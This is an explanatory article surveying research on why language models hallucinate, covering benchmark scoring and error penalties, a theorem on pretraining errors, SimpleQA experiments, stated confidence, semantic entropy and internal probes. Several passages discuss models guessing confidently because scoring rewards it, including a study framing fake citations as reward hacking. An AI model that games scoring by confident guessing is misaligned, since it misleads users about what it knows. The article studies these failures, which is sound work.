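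Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can know a lot and still decline most of what it doesn't know. This ability doesn't seem to depend on size. At the launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, got only 16% right but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the questions it didn't get right, a far lower rate than Anthropic's larger model had. GPT-5, one of the two most accurate models, had a rate of 81%. Artificial Analysis (2025) then attributed Anthropic's lead to its low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's places to accuracy. A year later, Google has the low rates, and Anthropic's most accurate model earns most of its score through accuracy. Such changes within a year seem to result more from training decisions than from capability.

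This seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were better at judging their own answers. But they measured whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, while Artificial Analysis measures whether the model declines to answer. A model may be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful and still give them all. Failure rates in HalluHard fall from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 is better at either task, because a model that knows more will also make fewer unsupported claims.

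Thinking before answering doesn't have a consistent effect. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often with thinking than without, particularly on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often. In law, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46% with no thinking, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with a lot. Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% whatever the setting. More thinking also produced longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to be wrong.

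### How a test can mislead

**Multiple-choice tests hide gaps.** Suppose a system knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it will guess about 15 of the other 60 correctly and score 55, so the score hides a quarter of its gaps. A system can also often improve its guesses by ruling out two of the options without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated when they chose between lettered options. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and the models avoided choosing it even when it was correct. Good calibration in the ordinary format therefore shows that a model can compare the answers it is given. It is weaker evidence that the model would notice if they were all wrong, which is closer to what a user needs.

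**A model may have seen the questions.** Published tests can end up in the training data, like the outcomes of past events, which makes a model's accuracy and calibration look better than they are. The usual check is to keep some questions private and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026 and found that, on average, their public and private scores were within 0.2 points of each other. That is good evidence against memorisation on this test. Scale Labs also holds back a set of private questions for Humanity's Last Exam but doesn't publish scores on them.

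**Lenient grading favours systems that guess.** If a grader passes three in every ten wrong answers from systems A and B, perhaps because they look close enough, A gains 13 points of accuracy and B gains 3, because A gave more wrong answers. A's lead in accuracy grows from 5 points to 15, and B's lead in precision shrinks from 27 points to 19. Jackson and colleagues try to prevent this with the "partly right" grade. If the heat from a ton of coal coke is 24.8 million units, a reply of 25 is only partly right and earns nothing, while 28.0 is wrong. Even a careful change of grader can affect the results. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade several of its tests, and scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed largely the same.

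**Whether a model admits ignorance can depend on how the question is worded.** *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked what kind of coal is brown and fibrous, and correctly answers lignite. When the same question follows the words "Do you know the answer?", the model claims not to know. In another example, the model admits ignorance when asked directly, but gives a detailed false answer when asked whether it knows. These two cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. They still make it harder to say that the model "knows what it doesn't know", because its answer to these questions depends on how one asks.

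Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer much more often when asked for a short fact than when asked for a long, open-ended answer. Quiz questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave when asked for a four-page briefing. A company that wants to use a model for briefings should test it on briefings, with the company's own instructions in place, and try several wordings before trusting the result.

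## Why systems guess, and how scoring can stop rewarding it

Artificial Analysis tells models to answer only if they are confident, but Claude Fable 5.1 still gives a wrong answer to roughly 70% of the questions it doesn't get right. In the best-known explanation of such guessing, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), a group of four computer scientists, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, argue that it has two causes. First, learning to predict text leads a model to produce false statements even if everything in its training data is true. Second, developers then compare models using tests on which a guess can gain points but "I don't know" cannot.

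### Recognising true statements and writing only true ones

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, is called *pretraining*. Kalai and colleagues compare two things that a pretrained model can do. It can write a statement, or someone can use it to sort statements into valid and false ones, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Their Theorem 1 shows that a model that sorts badly must also write many false statements:

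err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

- *err* is the probability that a text the model writes contains an error.
- *V* is the set of plausible texts that are valid, including "I don't know", and *E* is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- *err<sub>iiv</sub>* (for "is it valid?") is the share of mistakes in the sorting task. Half of the texts to sort are valid ones from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
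- *δ* compares how often the model's own texts and texts from the training source fall above that cut-off. It is the difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked for one person's birthday, which the training data never mention. There are 365 possible answers, 1 valid and 364 false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, which makes err<sub>iiv</sub> one half. No answer is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. According to the theorem, the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or about 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

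The proof deals with two kinds of sorting mistake.

1. The model accepts a false text. It then also writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|. In the sorting task, the same text comes up with a probability of only half of 1/|E|, so the writing errors are at least twice the sorting errors.
2. The model rejects valid texts. Suppose these make up a share *m* of the training source, and therefore *m*/2 of the sorting task. If δ is 0, the model itself writes texts below the cut-off with probability *m*. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors.

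A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs, and this is consistent with the theorem because δ is large. If the training source always gives the birthday, the model gives "I don't know" a probability above the cut-off, but the reply never appears in the source, so δ is 1 and the theorem no longer implies any errors. But pretraining tends to make δ small, which pushes a model away from this solution. If δ were large, the model could predict its training text better by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off together.

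Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This form concerns how often the model writes certain texts, not the confidence it states in an answer. A chat system that declines to answer whenever it is unsure can have a large δ and still state its confidence accurately.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They use the number of facts that appear once because it indicates how many never appear at all. The model may have memorised the facts that appeared once, so the errors need not be about those.

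This idea comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them from species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species new to her is about 20%. To see why, we can remove one record from her notebook at random and treat it as the next bird. Its species is new only if no other record mentions it, which is true of 20 of the 100 records.

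In the same way, if 20 out of every 100 birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else, about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people the model has never met. It can't work those dates out, and a guess is almost always wrong. The full result holds with at least 99% probability, whatever method the model uses to learn:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

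Here *N* is the number of training examples, *sr* is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and |E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With *sr* at 20% and δ at 0, the minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million. For ten thousand examples, the formula gives a negative minimum, which rules out no error rate.

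Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training data does little to solve the problem, because a model that imitates text learns how often *people* say they don't know something. If someone writes that she doesn't know Zdan's birthday, the model can't learn from this which birthdays are missing from its own training data.

The setting is highly simplified. Every training text is true, each answer can be written only one way, and users ask about each subject as often as the training data mention it. The answers also follow no pattern, which is roughly true of birthdays but less so of many other facts. A person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, so a model can do better on nationalities than the formula predicts. Kalai and colleagues say that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the relationship between errors and facts that appear once.

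The rarity of a fact in the training data can't explain every kind of false statement. Published papers tend to be mentioned in many places, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be poorly suited to the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, predicted each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model used only "out of", so it had no basis for choosing "her mind" over "his mind".

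The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3, probably in part because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning can fix this kind of mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model was never given, such as a person's birthday.

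This result is about ordinary facts, unlike the diagonal arguments that every model must hallucinate. But it applies only to pretrained models. Developers then train them further to hold conversations and make fewer false statements, and during this training, a model could learn to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score models discourages this.

### What a wrong answer should cost

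Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never scores worse than declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, notes that a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

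Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

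The usual remedy is an *error penalty*, which takes *L* points off for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The table also rescores systems A and B, which were asked the same 100 questions. A got 55 right and 43 wrong, while B got 50 right and 10 wrong.

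| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% confidence | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | 55 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | 12 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −74 | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −332 | −40 |

A scores higher than B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.15. With a penalty of 9, a program that declines every question would beat both, because only 83% of B's answers are right and B would need more than 90% to score above zero.

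A might behave differently if it knew the penalty, but its overconfidence would still lower its score. With a penalty of 3, it would give the 80 answers it had stated 80% or 95% confidence in. Of these, 49 were right and 31 wrong, so it would score −44. If an engineer first corrected its confidence by subtracting 28 points, none of its answers would reach the 75% needed to justify answering. A would then decline everything and score 0, which is the best it can do with only those three levels of confidence.

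Error penalties are an old idea, used in India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. They also propose doing this in well-known benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests, which AI developers can ignore.

Stating the penalty matters because the right penalty depends on the situation. Making up what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than making up how many people a lift can carry. If the penalty is hidden, a model may lose points because it was more or less cautious than the test's designers wanted. If it is stated, a good model can guess freely when the penalty is small and decline more often when it is large, as students do in exams. *I-CALM* (2026) takes a similar approach outside tests, encouraging a model, without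 retraining it, to abstain when it is unsure.

### An experiment with 4,326 short questions

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two small OpenAI models, first without explaining the scoring, and then telling them to guess because only right answers would count.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
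|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models were not told how answers would be scored, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini. The extra guesses raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56, so declining had been better than guessing for most of those questions.

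In their main experiment, in February 2026, they tested whether scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, it submits the first answer. If they don't, it says "I don't know".

The experiment used four leading models of the time. In some runs the prompt stated the credit for declining to answer, and in others it left the scoring unstated. Credit for declining works like a penalty for wrong answers, so 75% credit gives a model the same incentive to be careful as a penalty of 3 points. The figures below are points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it.

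| | Scoring not stated, *L* = 0 | Scoring not stated, *L* = 1 | Scoring stated, *L* = 0 | Scoring stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. But the first two columns show that while GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a check that removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

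When the researchers stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At *L* = 0, where declining could earn nothing, the improvement came from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers. Stating the scoring also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 at a penalty of 1.

But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Models generally declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but not nearly often enough.

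It is unclear which version of the OpenAI model was used, because the paper names GPT-5 but the instructions for *Reproducing the experiments* list GPT-5.2. Some of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong, which is one reason Google researchers made a corrected version with 1,000 questions, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals*.

Wrong official answers matter more when the penalty for a wrong answer is high. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an estimate that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, contain errors. If a test's official answers were wrong that often, a perfect model would score 93.5 out of 100 with no penalty, but only 35 if it lost 9 points for each answer marked wrong. But mistakes in SimpleQA are unlikely to explain most of the result, since GPT-5 got only about 53% of its answers right when the scoring was not stated.

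### Do benchmarks really shape training?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose training data and methods. This is plausible, since companies publish these scores when they release a model. But the experiment used finished models, so it shows that an accuracy score would discourage a developer from adopting a useful check, not that such scores have made models guess.

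*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally. It proposes doing this by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply to each would be different.

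Companies can also reward honesty in their own training before benchmarks change, though it is convenient for them if public tests get most of the blame for their models' mistakes. OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

A 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, described by Ravikumar, gives more direct evidence that rewards in training can encourage guessing. The study used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The models were trained on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems that involve no tools. Afterwards, they were more likely to try to use tools they did not have. One explanation is that the models learned to always answer, because declining never earned a reward.

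Ravikumar accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved how their models abstain through training aimed at honesty, without changing the main benchmarks. He suspects that such training helps only when a model detects its own uncertainty, not when it is confident in a false answer, but he calls this a conjecture. He says the larger claim, that scoring has to change, would be refuted if a model got its errors below 10% on a suitable test of unanswerable questions without any change in scoring.

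The best score on AA-Omniscience, which has an error penalty of 1, rose from under 5 to 54 in a year, on a slightly changed set of questions. Developers may have trained their models to do well on this test, which would support Kalai and colleagues, or the improvement may have come from honesty training that they would have done anyway.

### People may prefer a confident answer

Developers also train chat systems on people's ratings of their replies. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) cites research suggesting that people sometimes prefer agreeable or convincingly written answers to true ones. If a rater can't tell that a detailed answer is false, she may well choose it over "I don't know". The training then rewards guessing, even if every benchmark penalises wrong answers.

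*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that using a language model as the judge can make the problem worse if the reward favours long and confident replies. Kalai and colleagues also note that such judges sometimes mark long, wrong answers to maths problems as correct.

Ratings and benchmarks both reward an answer that looks right, but nobody seems to have measured which contributes more to guessing. New benchmark rules would not change the ratings. For those, a company could ask raters to check the facts before choosing a reply, which would take longer and cost more.

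Customers' preferences are harder to change. Someone who tries systems A and B for an afternoon will notice that B declined 40 of 100 questions, but may not notice that 43 of A's answers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test with a stated penalty resembles ordinary use less than a test without one.

### A lack of incentive or a lack of ability?

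Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) offer a different explanation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't, which they suspect is inherently difficult. The comparison of Claude 4.1 Opus with Fable 5.1 fits their view, because the newer model improved entirely by knowing more.

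If they are right, penalties have a limited effect. Suppose a system gets 60% of its answers right but is equally confident in every answer. With a penalty of 3, it scores best by declining every question. That avoids 40 wrong answers out of every 100 but also loses 60 right ones, and the penalty doesn't help the system tell them apart.

Yona and colleagues suggest that the system should express how sure it is instead of either answering plainly or not answering. For example, it could reply, "I think it was 1837, but I'm not certain." They count only confident errors as hallucinations, so this reply would not be one even if the date were wrong. The user still gets a possible answer and a reason to check it. The wording has to match the model's actual uncertainty, because if every answer includes "I'm not certain", the user can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong.

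The SimpleQA experiment partly supports both sides. The models answered too often even when told that declining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit, so stating an incentive was not enough. But the consistency check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only about a seventh of its right ones. Asking the model twice evidently revealed uncertainty that it had not acted on when answering once. The check worked less well for Claude Opus 4.5, whose wrong answers fell from 30% to 20%. So at least some models could recognise more of their errors than they do, though perhaps not all of them.

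The two proposals are also compatible. Kalai and colleagues say that they kept their three categories (right, wrong and declined) simple on purpose, and that they would like tests to handle replies such as "I would guess". Such replies would be harder to mark, because someone would have to decide how much credit a hesitant wrong answer deserves.

### Penalties can also reward silence

Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. Three of them show how much the ranking depends on the penalty:

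| | Right | Wrong | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| A program that always declines | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first among the eight models, although it answered only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. Always declining would have beaten every model at both penalties. Such a ranking correctly shows that none of these models was worth relying on for these questions if mistakes mattered that much, but it is a poor guide to which model knows most. Ravikumar therefore recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties and how often each model declined.

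Training a model directly with penalties can cause similar trouble. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about how this kind of reinforcement learning can collapse. One plausible way this might happen is that the model starts declining every question. Every attempt then earns the same score, so training cannot teach it which questions it could have answered.

Penalties are also easiest to apply to short answers. A four-page briefing may contain forty claims, some trivial and some essential, and a single mark for the whole document would penalise a wrong middle initial as much as a wrong dose. This is why Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with a definite answer.

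### Have the main benchmarks changed?

The established benchmarks seem to have changed very little. In September 2026, Ravikumar found that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four of the most widely used, still gave no credit for declining to answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that got every question wrong would have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

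Newer tests, such as AA-Omniscience, show more progress. Google's FACTS leaderboard reports how often models hedge as well as how often they are right, and Anthropic used a net score like that of AA-Omniscience in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. These additions are useful, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate tests will change much while the most prominent ones still reward guessing.

If a developer publishes the percentages of right and wrong answers, buyers can rescore the system themselves without waiting for the benchmarks to change. They multiply the percentage of wrong answers by a penalty and subtract the result from the percentage of right answers. The penalty should be the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong answer. It might be zero for a pub quiz, but even 9 could be too low for advice on medicines.

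## Getting a warning: asking the model, resampling it or reading its internal state

Test results show how often a model is wrong, but a user wants a warning when the answer in front of her may be wrong. Suppose she asks a chat system when a small local museum opened, and it replies "1911". She can ask how sure it is. She or a developer can also ask the same question ten times and see whether the year changes. Someone with access to the model's internal numbers can look for a pattern that tends to come before wrong answers.

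| | Extra work for each answer | Who can do it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for its confidence | A few more words | Any user | The model states high confidence almost every time |
| Repeating the question | About ten more answers, and a comparison of what they mean | Anyone who can send the question repeatedly | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Reading its internal state | Almost none, once someone has trained a detector | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights | The detector meets a kind of question it was not trained on |

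### Asking for a percentage

The user can add "and tell me how sure you are, from 0% to 100%" to her question. The model writes the percentage as it writes everything else, by predicting what text is likely to come next, so the number may not match how often the model is right.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat-trained models with 3 to 9 billion weights stated nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right, so subtracting a fixed amount from every figure would not help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Larger models can do better, as at least one did on Humanity's Last Exam.

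A model's doubt may be a little more informative when expressed in words than in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on reasoning problems designed so that a conclusion either had to be true or only could be. The model could express doubt with a word such as "possibly", by abstaining, or with a number. It was generally overconfident, particularly when it had to give a number.

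*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that models seldom express uncertainty in words, and that their wording agrees only moderately with the uncertainty researchers can measure inside them. Users still rely on whatever confidence a model expresses.

### Why stated confidence runs high

Training on people's ratings is probably part of the reason. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that such training can make overconfidence worse, and that chat models are often more overconfident than the pretrained models they come from. It also traces much of the inflated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration, although stronger adjustments seemed to disrupt other useful processing.

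Mazzaccara and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Qwen3-4B. Many shared parts of the model push it towards certainty by default, and expressing doubt depends on a small number of specialised parts overriding them. Intervening on those specialised parts reduced the model's overconfident errors. The same parts were involved in other languages.

So a model can contain useful information about whether it is right without using it to choose the percentage it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that fits this. They could use the model's internal numbers to read both the likely accuracy of an answer and the confidence the model was about to state, but the two formed unrelated patterns, so either could change without the other.

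Output probabilities sometimes reveal doubt that a model's answers don't express. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model answered "yes" every time it was asked whether a conclusion followed logically, so its answers were no better than chance. But its output probabilities favoured "yes" over "no" more strongly when the conclusion did follow. The size of that difference separated conclusions that followed from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

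For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 99% for a typical valid argument and 90% for a typical invalid one. It will almost always reply "yes", but a developer can still get a useful test by accepting only a "yes" above 95%. A detector that read the model's internal state did better, scoring 0.96, but it needed training and access to the internals. The output probabilities are easier to get, since some companies return them with each answer.

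### Asking the same question ten times

A chat system usually picks each word partly at random, using probabilities from the model. If the model hasn't learned when the museum opened, it may give a different year each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such answers *confabulations*, meaning false answers that change for no relevant reason. For example, given identical instructions, one model sometimes named the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one with a very similar name.

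Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten.
2. A language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "1911" and "The museum opened its doors in 1911" form one group.
3. A program calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The third step gives the *semantic entropy*:

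SE = −Σ *p<sub>c</sub>* ln *p<sub>c</sub>*

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*, and Σ means the sum over all the groups. Suppose seven of the ten answers are 1911, two are 1921 and one is 1931.

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they all differed. A developer chooses a cut-off by trying the method on questions with known answers, and the system warns the user or declines to answer whenever the entropy is above it.

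The full method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but counting the answers works about as well. A developer can therefore use the counting version with a commercial model that returns only its replies.

In Kalai and colleagues' smaller version of this check, a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. In the museum example, two answers would agree about 54% of the time, so the check would often give no warning. Ten answers would all agree only about 3% of the time. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and sorting them takes more. If all ten answers differ, the sorter has to compare 45 pairs, each in both directions.

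Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biology and school maths. These are the average AUROC figures for predicting which answers were wrong:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after worked examples | 0.70 |
| The spread of exact wordings, ignoring meaning | 0.69 |
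| A detector trained on the model's internal state | 0.69 |

Sorting the answers by meaning clearly helps, because otherwise ten ways of saying "1911" look like ten different answers. But the models in this comparison, such as Llama 2, are several generations old. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking the model worked better with larger models, and suggested that it might catch up.

The sorting can also cause a false alarm by separating compatible answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the sorter put these in different groups.

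Long texts need more steps. One program split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the program compared those answers with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. A page with forty claims would need at least 120 extra answers, so few people would do this for an ordinary chat.

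### Cheaper versions

Researchers have since reduced the computation needed to estimate semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small detector to estimate it from the model's internal state. Once trained, the detector needs no repeated answers. It learns from the entropy, so the developer does not have to mark answers as right or wrong. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the repeated answers but uses Bayesian statistics to make the estimate with much less computation.

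*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims within longer replies. It samples 25 new replies to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. This avoids the need to write a question for each claim.

These versions still measure only how much the model's answers vary, so they share the main weakness of the original.

### The same mistake ten times

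The system that is firmly wrong about Australia's capital answers "Sydney" all ten times, so there is one group, *p* is 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A system that correctly answers "Canberra" ten times also gets 0. A hundred answers would not separate the two, because the score depends only on the model's probabilities, not on whether the answer is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. The method targets only confabulations, yet it did better than detectors that could in principle catch other kinds of error too. They argue from this that confabulations are a large share of all errors. That was a reasonable inference for the models they tested, but developers have since trained models to be more accurate and more decisive, so the share may well have changed.

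Semantic entropy hardly works on some kinds of question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists that the model often got wrong even when it could give the relevant facts separately. Semantic entropy identified the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Detectors that read the model's internal state reached between 0.57 and 0.66. A checker that could read full profiles of the scientists did far better, reaching 0.99.

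Low entropy therefore means that the model's answers are consistent, but a user who needs the right answer still has to check it. The most common answer can also be right when entropy is high. In the museum example, either 1911 or 1921 may be right.

### Training a detector on the model's internal state

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called *activations*. The list often has thousands of entries. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read something from it, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Building one takes four steps:

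1. The model answers several hundred or several thousand questions with known answers.
2. For each question, a program saves the activations at a fixed point, for example just before the answer begins.
3. Somebody marks each answer right or wrong.
4. A program finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted total is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

For a new question, the probe multiplies the activations by these weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. This takes almost no time compared with writing the answer, and the warning can arrive before the model starts writing.

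If most of the wrong answers in a probe's training questions are about chemistry, the probe may learn to recognise chemistry instead of wrong answers, and it will then be useless on history questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse on a different set of questions from the one they trained it on. A company that uses a probe should therefore test it on its own customers' questions. Semantic entropy does not learn from examples, so it does not have this problem with new kinds of questions.

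### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

Researchers also look for existing patterns inside a model that affect whether it answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with Google's small Gemma 2 models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few simpler patterns, called *features*, from a large set. People can then see which texts activate each feature.

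The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones. The second responded, for example, to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost every question, even about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the feature, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

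The features came from the pretrained model, but they also affected refusals in the chat version. Chat training seems to have linked an existing signal of familiarity to the reply "I don't know". That signal had a much weaker link to what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features pushes the model to say that it has too little information to answer. If a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default and the model answers. The model does not know the name Michael Batkin, so the default stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers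 artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Claude was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default, so the model gave a plausible guess. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it said it could not name a paper. This effect may also explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' test guessed more about obscure real works than about invented ones.

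Users should be especially careful with minor details about famous people, because a model can know who someone is without knowing a particular fact about them.

It is less certain that these features are the main control over declining. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a push about twice as large as the model's whole set of activations at that point. Anthropic's researchers also used much stronger interventions than would occur naturally, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the pattern that best detects an unfamiliar name differs from the one that controls whether the model hallucinates. The detecting pattern could even distinguish obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly.

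### Detecting an unfamiliar name and answering anyway

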